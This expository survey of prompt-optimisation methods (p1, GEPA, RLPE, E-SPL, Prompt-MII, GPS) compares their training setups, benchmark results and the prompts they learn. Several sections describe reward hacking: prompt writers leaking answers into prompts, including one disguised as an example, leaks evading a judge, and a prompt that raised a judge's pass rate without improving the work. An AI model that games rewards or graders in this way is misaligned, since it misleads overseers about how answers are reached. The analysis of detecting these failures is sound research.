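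### Keeping the questions that separate prompts

p1 begins with a measurement. The untrained writer produces a set of prompts, and the follower answers each question many times under each of them. For every possible subset of a chosen size, the program calculates the variance of the prompts' average scores and subtracts the estimated variance among responses. It keeps the subset with the largest result and trains the writer on that alone. The default size is two, and 30 questions form 435 pairs. Scoring whole subsets matters because two questions that each separate the prompts strongly, but in opposite directions, cancel out and receive a low score.

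Without the subtraction, the program would favour questions with success rates near 0.5, where results vary most by chance. Gao and colleagues also decided against dividing the signal by the noise because they found the ratio unstable. It would also favour questions that the follower almost always gets right or wrong, where the noise is tiny. *Signal and Noise* (2025) does choose questions by such a ratio, but to make benchmarks better at guiding decisions about model development. *RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026) uses a simpler filter for training a prompt writer, dropping questions on which strong prompts do no better than weak ones.

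The measurement takes 61,440 answers, with 16 prompts and 128 answers per prompt to each of 30 questions. Training on the full set with one answer per question would use the same number in 128 steps.

### What two questions achieved

In the mathematics comparison, the writer trained on either one question or thirty, with about the same number of answers per prompt at each training step. Gao and colleagues tested the resulting prompts on two AIME exams and two rounds of the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). The table gives the 4-billion-parameter follower's accuracy in per cent.

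| Training questions from AIME 2024 | Gain in training reward | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | HMMT Nov 2025 | HMMT Feb 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 47.0 | 54.4 | 40.7 | 27.9 |
| All 30 | 0 | 47.2 | 54.6 | 40.3 | 27.0 |
| Four selected | 0.04 | 48.2 | 55.7 | 42.1 | 28.1 |
| Numbers 1 and 23 | 0.21 | 54.0 | 62.2 | 45.4 | 29.4 |
| Numbers 17 and 27 | 0.09 | 50.1 | 57.2 | 42.3 | 28.3 |
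| Number 23 alone | 0.07 | 47.8 | 55.2 | 41.3 | 28.0 |
| Number 25 alone | 0.07 | 45.0 | 51.3 | 38.6 | 26.1 |

Training on the top-ranked pair, questions 1 and 23, raised accuracy on AIME 2025 by 7 percentage points. GEPA's accuracy stayed close to the base model's, even when GEPA used the same pair for training or for choosing among its candidates. The best prompt from this pair also improved the accuracy of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, a larger model from the same family, although the writer had never received a reward from that model.

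*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of noise in test scores, one from sampling answers and one from the choice of questions. Gao and colleagues averaged 64 answers to each question, which limits the error from sampling answers to about one percentage point at most on a 30-question exam. Averaging does not reduce the noise from the choice of questions, so another 30 questions of the same standard might have shown a larger or smaller gain. The rise in accuracy on all four exams is therefore better evidence than the size of the gain on any one of them.

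Results were weaker with Qwen3-1.7B as the follower. The better of two selected pairs raised its accuracy by 1.4 points on AIME 2025 and 2.0 on AIME 2026, but lowered it by half a point on the February HMMT round. One run that trained on a single question raised the training reward by 0.29, the largest gain for this follower, but lowered accuracy on all four exams.

On IFBench, training on selected questions worked less well than training on all of them. Training on all 64 questions raised the 4-billion-parameter follower's score from 35.0% to 39.5%. With 16, 4 and 1 selected questions, it reached 37.4%, 35.7% and 35.4%. The gain in training reward, however, rose from 0.15 with all the questions to 0.38 with one. When the full set already gives a usable signal, discarding questions mostly leads the writer to fit the ones that remain.

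The mathematics results don't show how much the selection rule itself contributes, because the table compares selected pairs with the full set but not with pairs chosen at random. The single-question runs suggest that variance is a useful guide, but they measured improvement only on the training question. Gains on AIME 2025 also differed widely between the two selected pairs, at 7.0 and 3.1 points. Gao and colleagues say it is still unclear when performance on a subset predicts performance on the whole task, and their analysis covers only rewards of 1 or 0.

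### What the learned prompts contain

The prompt from questions 1 and 23 contains almost no mathematics. The follower has to copy out the problem, write down its "Thoughts", and then give the answer. The thoughts should be unedited plain text, including every dead end, doubt and change of mind. The prompt repeats many of these directions several times and ends with leftover instructions to wait for a problem.

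The prompt from questions 17 and 27 forbids mathematical notation and concise reasoning, requires wrong guesses and wrong calculations, and includes the sentence "Your thinking must be messy, unprofessional, and clearly flawed." It raised accuracy on all four exams, even though its instructions, taken literally, are bad advice for a mathematics competition. Unlike RLPrompt's strings, this prompt is readable, but a person who judged it by its meaning would still have predicted the wrong effect.

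Both prompts exaggerate the engineer's original request for a model that reasons "like a human". Training seems to have amplified a phrase that was already in the writer's input. A different request might have led the writer to produce different prompts.

GEPA's prompt for the same exam is full of specific mathematics, including a worked solution to one of the 2024 training questions. The solution gives the final answer, 23, which does not help on other exams. Gao and colleagues conclude that GEPA memorises while p1 generalises. The examples fit that description, but p1's results with single questions show that it can also overfit.

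### How general the learned text is

A writer cannot learn much mathematics from two questions, and the follower's weights never change. A prompt that helps on four other exams and with a larger model must therefore draw out something these models can already do. The most likely candidate is long, exploratory reasoning with frequent backtracking. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 has no separate thinking mode, so a prompt that makes it reason at length could have a large effect. Gao and colleagues ran Qwen3-1.7B with its thinking mode on, and it gained much less. Singhal and colleagues also believe that prompts work mostly by guiding reasoning. Comparing the learned prompt with a hand-written one that only asks for long, unpolished working would help test this explanation.

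Training a model's weights on very little data can have a similar effect. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) ranked training examples by how much the model's accuracy on them had varied. Training on a single top-ranked example worked well, but many examples with moderate or low variance also improved results on a mathematics benchmark by roughly 30% or more. If p1 also works by drawing out an existing ability, many pairs of questions might work, provided they reward the same style of reasoning.

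That style may not suit other tasks. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (Gong and Wen, 2026) examined about 2,100 revisions made by the prompt optimiser DSPy. Revisions that encouraged the model to monitor its own reasoning were associated with better results on tasks that require working through a sequence. Revisions that added directives such as "make sure to" or "do not" were associated with mathematics results about 10 points worse than those of other revisions. Yet p1's best prompt contains "do not" more than a dozen times and still helped with mathematics. The two findings are compatible because Gong and Wen's data are observational, and because the models already averaged 97% on their elementary mathematics tasks, so scores had far more room to fall than to rise.

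Newer models may give a prompt writer even less signal to learn from. Yang and Li (2026), in *Compile as Hypothesis*, compared four kinds of prompt search on strong reasoning models and found no significant gain in accuracy, except that GEPA raised GPT-6's score on a financial analysis task by 0.14. They attribute about a quarter of that gain to the prompt having reconstructed the scoring rules. They argue that prompts can correct misunderstandings about format and instructions but cannot supply missing knowledge or make up for too little room to answer. Some of their tests used only 20 questions and could have missed small gains. On AIME, however, qwen3.8-flash answered all 60 questions from 2024 and 2025 correctly. If the success rate is 1 under every prompt, both the signal and the noise are zero, so the writer receives no update.

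## RLPE, GEPA and E-SPL: training a prompt writer or searching for a prompt

p1's writer learns only from scores and never sees a wrong answer. People who write prompts usually read some of the model's failures first and add directions to prevent them. GEPA and RLPE both automate this, and both produce one task-level instruction for a frozen model. GEPA is a search, in which a language model with fixed weights revises a prompt repeatedly and a program keeps the revisions that score well. RLPE trains the writer with GRPO to produce a good prompt at the first attempt. E-SPL searches for prompts in much the same way as GEPA, but reinforcement learning changes the follower's weights at the same time.

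### How GEPA revises a prompt

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, begin with a short prompt, a set of training questions and a program that scores answers. They set some of the questions aside for validation. The search then repeats four steps until the follower has made a fixed number of attempts:

- GEPA picks a prompt from a pool, which at first contains only the starting prompt.
- The follower answers a small batch of questions under that prompt.
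- A language model reads the prompt, the follower's working, the scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error message, and writes a revised prompt.
- The follower answers the same batch under the revision. If the score improves, the revision joins the pool and the follower answers all the validation questions under it.

At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on the validation questions.

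No weights change, so the revising model's output probabilities for a given input stay the same. The search improves because later revisions start from better prompts. Each revision also uses more information than a policy gradient does, because the revising model can read where an attempt went wrong, while GRPO reduces the attempt to one number.

GEPA compares prompts on each validation question separately, because a search that always revised the prompt with the best average could use its whole budget on small changes to one idea. Suppose prompt A succeeds on questions 1, 2 and 3, prompt B only on question 4, and prompt C on questions 1 and 2. C has a better average than B, but A succeeds wherever C does, so GEPA drops C. It keeps B, the only prompt that works on question 4, and picks A three times as often as B because A leads on three questions. With Qwen3-8B, this rule raised the average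 score on four tasks by 12.4 points, compared with about 6 points when the search always revised the best prompt.

The resulting prompts can contain a lot of detail about a task. One system answers questions by searching for documents twice, and its starting prompt for the second search was one line asking for a query. GEPA's version for GPT-4.1 mini explains that the first search usually covers only one of the things the question involves, and tells the model to search for what is missing. For example, if the first document gives the population of a small parish and the question asks about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

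### GEPA compared with GRPO

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on six tasks. GRPO trained the weights of the follower, Qwen3-8B, so the experiment compares changing the prompt with changing the model that answers. Neither method trained a prompt writer. GRPO used 24,000 attempts on each task. The scores are percentages.

| Task | Starting point | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
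| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (keeping private details from an outside model) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| IFBench (obeying constraints) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

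GEPA's lead comes mostly from the two document-search tasks, where a general rule about what to search for can help on nearly every question. GRPO did better on AIME, where general rules help less.

Agrawal and colleagues state that GEPA used up to 35 times fewer attempts. That figure comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 attempts. Over complete runs, it used 3 to 13 times fewer. Most of GEPA's attempts were for validation, which is used only to choose between prompts, so the revising model did not read them.

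The size of the advantage also depends on how well GRPO works in the comparison. *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs* (Ziems, Soylu and colleagues, 2026) adapted GRPO to systems that call a model several times with different prompts. On the paper's version of HoVer, the adapted GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's score from 60.6% to 71.0%, compared with 69.3% for MIPROv2, an older prompt search method. A later variant of the adapted GRPO reached 75.3%. The different starting scores show that this version of HoVer isn't the one Agrawal and colleagues used, so these numbers don't overturn their result. But GRPO's 3-point gain in the table may understate how much it can improve scores on this kind of task.

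Search used far less compute in both studies. MIPROv2 took an average of 1.4 hours on one GPU, while Ziems and colleagues' GRPO runs took 18.7 hours on two.

### When a search finds little

*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) notes that several methods that search for a prompt report especially large gains when the starting prompt is weak or the task leaves plenty of room to improve. The one-line prompt for document search is an example of a weak starting prompt.

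GEPA also needs failures that point to a general rule. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) aimed to make Qwen3-8B endorse users' actions about as often as people do. Each response scored 1 if it matched one person's verdict on whether to endorse the action, and 0 otherwise. After about 8,000 scored responses, GEPA had accepted no revisions, so the final prompt was identical to the first. One person's verdict may depend on who that person is, in which case a mismatch gives little indication of how to improve the prompt.

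The results of a search also depend on the model that revises the prompts, because the search can only choose among the revisions that model proposes. *P^2O* (2026) uses GEPA inside a larger training method. In its tests on hard mathematics problems, prompts averaged 24.4% when a separate teacher model wrote the revisions and 16.2% when the model being trained wrote them. This dependence on the revising model is the main argument for RLPE, which trains the model that writes the prompts.

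### How RLPE trains its writer

Singhal and colleagues use Qwen3.5-9B as the writer and gpt-oss-20b, set to low reasoning effort, as the follower. The writer reads ten of the follower's traces, each containing a question, the follower's reasoning and reply, a label marking the reply right or wrong, and the correct answer. It then produces a system prompt and a template for the user's message, with a placeholder for the question. The writer is not needed after that, unlike writers that run on every query.

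The follower answers the same ten questions under the new prompt, and the reward is the share it gets right. A prompt in the wrong format earns −0.1 without being tried. Training lasts 50 steps, each with 32 sets of traces and eight prompts per set, for a total of 12,800 prompts. GRPO compares the eight prompts written from the same traces, but their rewards are noisy because each is based on only ten answers.

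The writer sees the correct answers to the questions that determine its reward, so it could score well by copying those answers into the prompt. Singhal and colleagues test on new questions, where the copied answers would not help.

They trained a separate writer for each of three benchmarks: Enigmata (puzzles), BIG-Bench Extra Hard, or BBEH (a mix of difficult reasoning tasks), and PlanBench (planning how to rearrange stacks of blocks). They did not train on JustLogic, a test of deduction. The table gives gpt-oss-20b's accuracy in per cent. For RLPE and the two commercial models, this is the average over ten prompts, each written from ten traces. GEPA and TextGrad, another search method that revises prompts from written criticism, used gpt-5.6-sol to write revisions and kept the prompt that did best on validation questions.

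| Source of the prompt | Enigmata | BBEH | PlanBench | JustLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLPE (9B writer) | 51.6 | 27.5 | 46.6 | 53.0–54.4 |
| gpt-5.6-sol | 44.8 | 23.0 | 43.5 | 59.6 |
| claude-opus-5 | 41.4 | 22.2 | 58.1 | 55.4 |
| GEPA | below RLPE | below RLPE | 50.8 | 65.5 |
| TextGrad | below RLPE | below RLPE | 51.5 | 58.4 |

Training improved the writer. On Enigmata, its prompts raised the follower's score by 16.8 points over a plain prompt, compared with 5.5 before training. The gains were 12.2 points after training and 4.4 before on BBEH, and 41.4 and 17.1 on PlanBench.

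RLPE's lead over the commercial models on Enigmata and BBEH is less surprising given that its writer had trained on about 1,000 questions from each benchmark, while gpt-5.6-sol and claude-opus-5 were given ten traces at a time. The comparison with GEPA and TextGrad is more even, because both could use the training questions and also choose their best prompt using validation data. RLPE beat them on two of its three training benchmarks.

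The PlanBench result depends on a change made after training. During training, any valid plan counted as correct. Prompts from the commercial models often told the follower to put every block on the table and rebuild from there, a safe method that takes extra moves. Singhal and colleagues describe this as exploiting an ambiguity in the benchmark, although they had told the prompt writers that a plan did not have to be the shortest. For the final test, they switched to a version that accepts only the shortest plans. This lowered gpt-5.6-sol's score by 23.0 points and RLPE's by 15.9. On the task RLPE had trained for, gpt-5.6-sol was therefore ahead, with about 66.5% to RLPE's 62.5%.

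### What the trained writer produces

The appendix includes one prompt that the writer produced for BBEH during training. It calls the follower "an Advanced Reasoning Engine" and forbids it to guess or to use words such as "probably" and "maybe". It also instructs the follower to write out every step, check its result once, assume that every problem has a solution, and keep up its effort however hard the problem seems. The template for the user's message repeats much of this and specifies the last-line format that the grading program requires.

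Only a little of the advice concerns particular kinds of problem, such as listing the clues of a long puzzle and checking them one by one. The writer had been told to avoid specialising, because BBEH ranges from faulty tables to sarcasm. Most of the advice is to work for longer and not give up, which probably matters for a follower set to low reasoning effort. Singhal and colleagues chose benchmarks on which gpt-oss-20b gained roughly 10 to 15 points or more from a higher effort setting. RLPE's prompts added about as much on Enigmata and BBEH, so they may have part of the same effect as raising the effort setting.

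p1's best prompt told its follower to write down every doubt and dead end, and this one forbids the follower to express doubt. Both writers had earned their rewards from accuracy. The two prompts share a demand for long, explicit working, which may matter more than what either one says about uncertainty. Since the reward ignores everything except correct answers, it would also not discourage a prompt that made the follower sound more confident than it should.

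### New tasks, new followers and second drafts

JustLogic tests whether RLPE's writers learned to write prompts in general. The three writers scored between 53.0% and 54.4%, compared with 50.0% for the untrained writer and 48.4% for the plain prompt. Some skill carried over, although the smallest of the three gains could be due to chance. GEPA scored 65.5%. It used a stronger writer, gpt-5.6-sol, and its search could draw on 4,900 JustLogic questions, whereas each RLPE prompt came from ten. When gpt-5.6-sol wrote prompts in one attempt, it scored 59.6%, so the search added about 6 points.

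Transfer to other followers was uneven. The writer trained on Enigmata read ten traces from each new model and wrote prompts for it. The larger gpt-oss-120b, from the same family as the original follower, gained 12.3 points on average. gpt-5-nano gained 1.2 points, while claude-haiku-4-5 lost 1.7, gpt-5.4-nano lost 2.7 and gemma-4-26b lost 3.4. The best of ten prompts raised gpt-5-nano's score by 8.5 points and gemma-4-26b's by 2.8, but choosing the best prompt by its test score exaggerates the gain, and a user would need extra questions to identify it. Agrawal and colleagues saw better transfer with GEPA. Prompts they evolved for Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts evolved for GPT-4.1 mini itself.

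RLPE doesn't train the writer to revise prompts, but the trained writer could do it anyway. When it revised the untrained writer's prompts, scores on Enigmata rose by 9.6 points, compared with 2.8 when gpt-5.6-sol revised them and 2.0 when claude-opus-5 did. On BBEH, revisions by each of the three raised scores by between 4 and 5 points. The revised prompts still scored lower than those the trained writer produced from scratch. The trained writer may have been making the drafts more like the prompts it already writes, without identifying many of their specific flaws.

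When models revised their own prompts, almost all the gains were under 3 points. The exception was the untrained writer on PlanBench, whose first drafts were poor. A second reading of ten traces therefore adds little when the first draft is already good. GEPA improves prompts more by repeating the process many times and testing each revision before accepting it.

### Training one writer on thousands of tasks

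Each RLPE writer learned from one benchmark. *Prompt-MII* (Xiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained a writer on 3,430 text-classification datasets so that it could write instructions for new ones. The writer reads labelled examples from a dataset and produces an instruction, which a frozen copy of the same base model follows. Unlike RLPE, Prompt-MII calculates the reward on 20 examples the writer has not seen, so copying the examples it has seen into the instruction brings no reward by itself.

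Xiao and colleagues (2026) illustrate the effect of training with a set of forum posts labelled only 0, 1, 2 or 3. Given ten examples, the untrained writer suggested looking at tone, polite language and requests for help. From the same ten, the trained writer inferred that label 0 meant advice on computer hardware and label 2 meant advice on other subjects, such as careers. F1, a measure of classification accuracy from 0 to 1, rose from 0.241 with the untrained writer's instruction to 0.829 with the trained writer's.

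Across 90 new datasets, training raised Llama-3.1-8B's average F1 from 0.343 to 0.433 when the writer saw 20 examples. Putting 100 examples directly in the follower's context gave 0.430 but took about 11,500 tokens instead of 900. With 50 examples, Prompt-MII reached 0.416 and GEPA reached 0.296.

That last comparison favors the trained writer, because GEPA made only about 150 model calls for each dataset, compared with thousands of attempts in Agrawal and colleagues' experiments. The revising model was also small, and Xiao and colleagues suspect that it could not reflect usefully on its mistakes. Still, the result shows that a writer trained on many related tasks can produce a good instruction for a new one in a single call. Here too, the writer did best with the follower it had trained with. Instructions from the Llama writer helped a Qwen follower, but less than those from a writer trained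 with Qwen.

### E-SPL: changing the prompts and the follower together

GEPA and RLPE keep the follower frozen. E-SPL, described in *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning can Facilitate Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026), trains the follower while searching for prompts. At each step, E-SPL draws several system prompts from a population, and the follower answers each problem several times under each one.

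E-SPL uses the same rewards to update the weights and to rank the prompts. Suppose answers to a problem earn an average reward of 0.6 under prompt A and 0.4 under prompt B. For the weight update, E-SPL compares each answer's reward with the average under the same prompt, so a correct answer, with a reward of 1, has an advantage of 0.4 under A and 0.6 under B. This trains the follower to answer well under either prompt. E-SPL then compares the two averages and ranks A above B.

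Scores from different steps are hard to compare because both the problems and the follower have changed. E-SPL therefore uses only the ranking of prompts within each step, which it feeds into TrueSkill, a rating system that tracks an estimate of skill and its uncertainty. It favours prompts with high or uncertain ratings, so that new ones are tried. After each step, a copy of the model from before training reads the answers given under the best prompt, lists the mistakes and edits the prompt. Another operation, crossover, combines prompts that did best on different problems. E-SPL thus searches for prompts without training the model that writes them. Results were slightly worse when the follower, which keeps changing during training, wrote the edits instead.

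Zhang and colleagues argue that the prompts come to hold declarative knowledge, which can be stated as rules, such as when to try a particular method for sums over pairs of integers. They argue that the weights acquire procedural knowledge, the skill of carrying out a solution. They tested the method with DeepSeek-V3.1 on mathematics and gpt-oss-120b on questions that require a search engine. The table gives success rates in per cent.

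| Test | Base model | Prompts only | Weights only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeyondAIME, after training on easier AIME problems | 36.5 | 40.0 | 38.8 | 45.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 48.6 | 57.3 | 56.3 | 60.6 |
| HMMT, November 2025 | 39.3 | 48.6 | 50.0 | 52.7 |
| Questions with a search engine | 6.6 | 34.0 | 44.2 | 48.6 |

Learning prompts and training weights together gave the best result on all four tests. If the prompts and weights learned entirely separate things, the combined gain might be about the sum of the two individual gains. On BeyondAIME it was larger, at 8.6 points compared with a sum of 5.8. That result, a score of 45.1%, comes from a run without crossover, and the run with crossover reached 42.5%. On the other three tests the combined gain was clearly smaller than the sum, which suggests that the weights could also learn much of what the prompts supplied. Testing the trained weights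 without the learned prompts would show more directly what each had learned.

Other experiments support combining prompt search with training, provided the search comes first. Ziems and colleagues searched for prompts with MIPROv2, then trained the follower under those prompts with GRPO. Average accuracy rose from 66.3% to 73.4%, compared with 70.0% for the search alone and 71.2% for GRPO alone. The researchers suggest that good prompts lead to more successful attempts early in training, which gives GRPO more to reinforce.

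Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Policy Optimization via Instruction-Policy Co-Evolution*, also revised a population of instructions during training. Their system answered questions using a search engine. With a 3-billion-parameter follower, it averaged 38.2%, compared with 32.2% for training under a fixed instruction. With a 7-billion-parameter follower, the scores were 39.3% and 36.5%. Part of the gain may come from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model that wrote the revisions. Optimising the instruction before training helped only slightly, and changing it after training made results worse. By then the follower had adapted to the instruction it trained with, so a prompt that worked better for the original model no longer helped.

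### Cost, reuse and a record to inspect

Training one RLPE writer takes up to 128,000 answers from the follower, because each of 12,800 prompts is tried on ten questions. That maximum is roughly 33 times the 3,900 or so attempts that GEPA averaged per task in Agrawal and colleagues' comparison. Once trained, the writer needs only ten traces and one call to produce a new prompt. Search is the better choice for someone with a single task and a few thousand attempts available. Training is worthwhile over many tasks, provided the writer works on them. Prompt-MII's writer does so within text classification, but the JustLogic results suggest that training on one benchmark is not enough to achieve this.

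The two approaches could also be combined, with a trained writer proposing the revisions in a search and a validation test filtering out its failures. This is plausible because RLPE can improve other models' drafts. Zhang and colleagues also suggest training the model that rewrites prompts as future work.

Searching for a prompt leaves a better record of how it was developed than training a prompt writer does. GEPA stores each accepted prompt with its parent and scores, so an engineer can see which revision introduced a rule and return to an earlier version. RLPE also produces a readable prompt, but most of what the prompt writer learned in training is in its weights, and an engineer can't tell from the prompt why a particular line is there.

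Reading the rules can expose errors. Zhang and colleagues found that one of E-SPL's prompts contained a faulty rule for calculating the largest number that divides every value of a polynomial. The rule treated a lower bound as the exact answer. They wrote a corrected version, which would have been much harder if the mistake had been in the weights. Finding the mistake still required knowledge of the mathematics, and the prompt had performed well despite it.

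An engineer who checks only the scores can miss that a new prompt has raised them without improving the system's work. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in which a language model judged the explanations given for detected defects. One prompt revision raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary the judge favored, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects. In a case like this, comparing the old and new prompts could show the engineer what had changed.

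Some effects of a prompt are hard to predict even when its text is short and looks harmless. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's objective and searched for additions that would lower GPT-5 mini's score on AIME 2025 without contradicting the task. The resulting prompt kept the original directions and added a few facts, including that honey never spoils and that dolphins sleep with one eye open. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%. The directions required the model to end with its answer in a set format, and under the new prompt it usually copied the format's placeholder instead of filling in a number.

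## GPS: a new prompt for every question, and answers hidden in the prompt

RLPE and GEPA produce one prompt for a whole task, so the prompt can't contain the answer to a question the writer has never seen. A writer that produces a new prompt for each question can do better in principle, but it can also solve the question and put the answer in the prompt, which is called answer leakage. The follower then only has to copy the answer, and the reward is as high as it would be for excellent advice.

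The reward depends only on the follower's answer, so it doesn't distinguish between giving advice and leaking an answer. Suppose the follower succeeds 50% of the time with the best honest advice, while the writer can solve 80% of the questions itself. If the follower copies any answer it receives, the average reward is 0.8 for leaking and 0.5 for advising, so training pushes the writer towards leaking.

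That is an improvement for someone who only wants correct answers from these two models. But a stronger follower that would have scored 90% without help scores 80% if it copies the leaked answers. A leaked answer also misleads anyone who reads the prompt to find out how the follower reached its conclusion.

### How GPS trains its writer

In *GPS* (General Per-Sample Prompter), Batorski and Swoboda (2025) wanted a writer that could produce prompts for unfamiliar tasks without further training. The writer and the frozen follower both start as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The writer receives a question, a short hand-written base prompt, and a request to improve that prompt for another model. It reasons inside one pair of tags, then puts the new prompt inside another. The follower sees the new prompt and the question, but not the reasoning.

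The training questions cover mathematics, multiple-choice questions on common sense, science and medicine, and short Python programs. Training uses GRPO, with a reward in four parts:

R = r_token + r_structure + r_format + r_alignment.

The first two parts reward the writer for using the tags properly. The third checks that the follower's answer has the expected form, such as an integer or a letter. The fourth is 1 for a correct answer, or 2 for a program that passes all its tests.

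The two models are the same size, but the setup still encourages the writer to leak answers. The writer can reason at length before it writes the prompt, while the base prompt for grade-school mathematics tells the follower to return only an integer. If the writer's prompt asked the follower to show its working, the response could lose the format reward. The writer can avoid that risk by solving the problem itself and putting the answer in the prompt.

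### A leaked answer disguised as an example

The appendix of *GPS* includes a prompt from a writer trained without protection against leakage. The task was to label a sentence from a film review as subjective or objective. The prompt describes the task, names the two labels and gives an example. The example is the same sentence that the follower has to classify, together with its correct label, "subjective".

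This prompt is easy to read, and someone who saw it without the question would find nothing wrong with it. Subjectivity was also not among the training tasks, so the prompt-writing model's tendency to leak answers had carried over to a new kind of question.

### Two remedies and what they miss

The first remedy is a judge, another frozen language model that checks whether each prompt contains the solution. If the judge finds that it does, the reward falls by 1. In the example above, leaking would then earn 0.8 − c, where c is the share of leaks that the judge detects, and advising would still earn 0.5. Leaking therefore earns more than advising if the judge detects fewer than 30% of leaks. For programs, a correct answer earns 2 but the deduction is still 1, so leaking earns more if the judge detects fewer than 60%.

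The judge is not shown the question or the correct answer, so some leaks are hard to catch. It cannot recognize when an example in the prompt is the test question, and its directions allow prompts to contain examples. A prompt could also work through all but the last step of a calculation without stating the answer.

The second remedy is to score some prompts on different questions. With probability p, usually 0.1, the follower answers a random set of other questions from the same task instead of the one the writer saw. If the prompt contains an answer to the original question, that answer is then useless or harmful.

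At p = 0.1, the effect depends on how the scores are combined. Suppose a leaked prompt always fails on other questions, while honest advice succeeds on half of them. If each swap counted as one average score, leaking would score 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and advising 0.5, so leaking would still score higher. But the paper's pseudocode adds up the scores from a swap. With n questions per swap, advising scores 0.45 + 0.05n, which exceeds leaking's 0.72 once n reaches six.

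Even then, swapping would do little against the leaked film-review prompt. Its directions are sound and its example is correctly labelled, so it could work just as well on other sentences. Swapping also penalises legitimate advice that suits only one question. Batorski and Swoboda acknowledge that their remedies make prompts adapt somewhat less to the question. The prompt they print for the same review after adding a remedy defines the two labels and doesn't mention the review, so it would work for any sentence.

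Both remedies apply only during training. When GPS is in use, the writer sees the question and no judge reads the prompt.

### Other ways to detect a leak

*Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) later tried a stricter check, giving the judge the correct answer along with the hint so that it can compare the two. But the judge flags only hints that state the answer or an equivalent expression, so partial solutions pass. Hints that state a wrong answer also pass, even though the writer has tried to solve the problem in those cases too.

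*One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) measures how much easier the correct answer is to predict after the question is rewritten. A judge model computes the perplexity of the correct answer given the original question, and again given the rewritten one. If the first figure divided by the second exceeds a threshold, the method penalizes the writer. For example, a fall from 20 to 2 gives a ratio of 10. This test can catch a hint that nearly gives away the answer without stating it, but it can also penalize a rewrite that only makes a confusing question clear.

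Leakage can also spread without any instruction to leak. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) describes a search for guidelines to give a prompt writer. The search overvalued guidelines under which the writer happened to leak the answer, though no guideline told it to copy the answer. A check for overlap between the prompt and the reference answer missed prompts that gave only a conclusion, such as "The best option is D", so the system also rejects prompts with such phrases. In RLAD, by Qu and colleagues, the writer also sees each problem, and the method includes a leakage check.

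### Results on tasks outside the training set

The table compares both versions of GPS with a hand-written prompt and with PRL, an earlier system from the same group. PRL trains a separate writer for each task. SAMSum is a set of chat dialogues to summarise, and ROUGE-1 measures how closely a summary's words match those of a human summary. ASSET is a set of sentences to simplify, and SARI scores the words that a simplification adds, keeps and deletes. The other rows show percentage accuracy. The last column gives results for a writer trained without seeing any questions.

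| Test | Hand-written | PRL | GPS, judge | GPS, swapping | Question hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMSum (ROUGE-1) | 32.76 | 42.47 | 38.08 | 40.03 | 36.88 |
| ASSET (SARI) | 43.77 | 52.26 | 52.09 | 48.10 | 44.11 |
| Subjectivity | 57.95 | 76.90 | 64.20 | 65.10 | 70.40 |
| Average of seven classification tasks | 75.59 | 82.14 | 78.61 | 77.83 | – |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 78.20 | 86.15 | 84.45 | 87.55 | – |

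GPS had trained on GSM8K, excluding the test questions, but on none of the other tasks. It still came close to PRL on summaries and matched it on simplification. Its classification results were more ordinary, since a second set of human-written instructions averaged 78.31%.

Hiding the question from the writer lowered scores for summaries and simplification but raised accuracy on subjectivity. Batorski and Swoboda conclude that one good prompt may be enough for simple classification, while generating text benefits from a prompt written for each input.

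Another possible reason is that the writer does part of the summarising. In one dialogue, Mr. Williams asks Ms. Blair out for coffee. The printed prompt for it instructs the follower to mention the invitation, her enthusiasm, the discussion of a particular coffee place and the agreement on a time. These points already make up most of a summary, so the follower has little left to do but join them together. A judge that looks for "the solution" has no clear rule for such a case, because choosing what to include is a large part of summarising.

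The GSM8K result is also hard to interpret because the paper does not report how many prompts contained an answer, or how well the prompt writer would have done by answering the questions itself.

### What happens with a stronger follower

The best evidence that the remedies work comes from changing the follower. Batorski and Swoboda tested prompts for 2,000 new problems from DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics questions, on Qwen2.5 models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters. Prompts from the unprotected writer did more harm to larger followers, while prompts from the protected writers let larger followers make better use of their ability. One would expect this if the unprotected writer were passing on its own answers, because a follower that copies those answers can be no more accurate than the writer.

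One of the protected writer's prompts may still show signs of leaking. The problem is to find the length of the longest geometric progression within a range of integers. The prompt lists some steps and continues, "The highest integer answer is found through these steps to be:", but then returns to the base prompt instead of giving a number. The 7-billion-parameter follower replied "No", although the correct answer is 6. The paper presents this as a good prompt that the small model was too weak to use, and reports that the 72-billion-parameter model solved the problem. But the unfinished sentence suggests that the writer had learned to lead up to an answer and then leave it out.

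### Taking the consensus of several prompts

A single sampled prompt may be a poor one, so GPS samples N prompts for each question and has the follower answer under each. It then keeps the answer that agrees best with the others, a method called minimum Bayes risk decoding. For labels, this is a majority vote. For summaries and simplifications, GPS chooses the output y_j with the highest average similarity to the rest:

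(1/(N − 1)) Σ u(y_j, y_k), summed over all k other than j.

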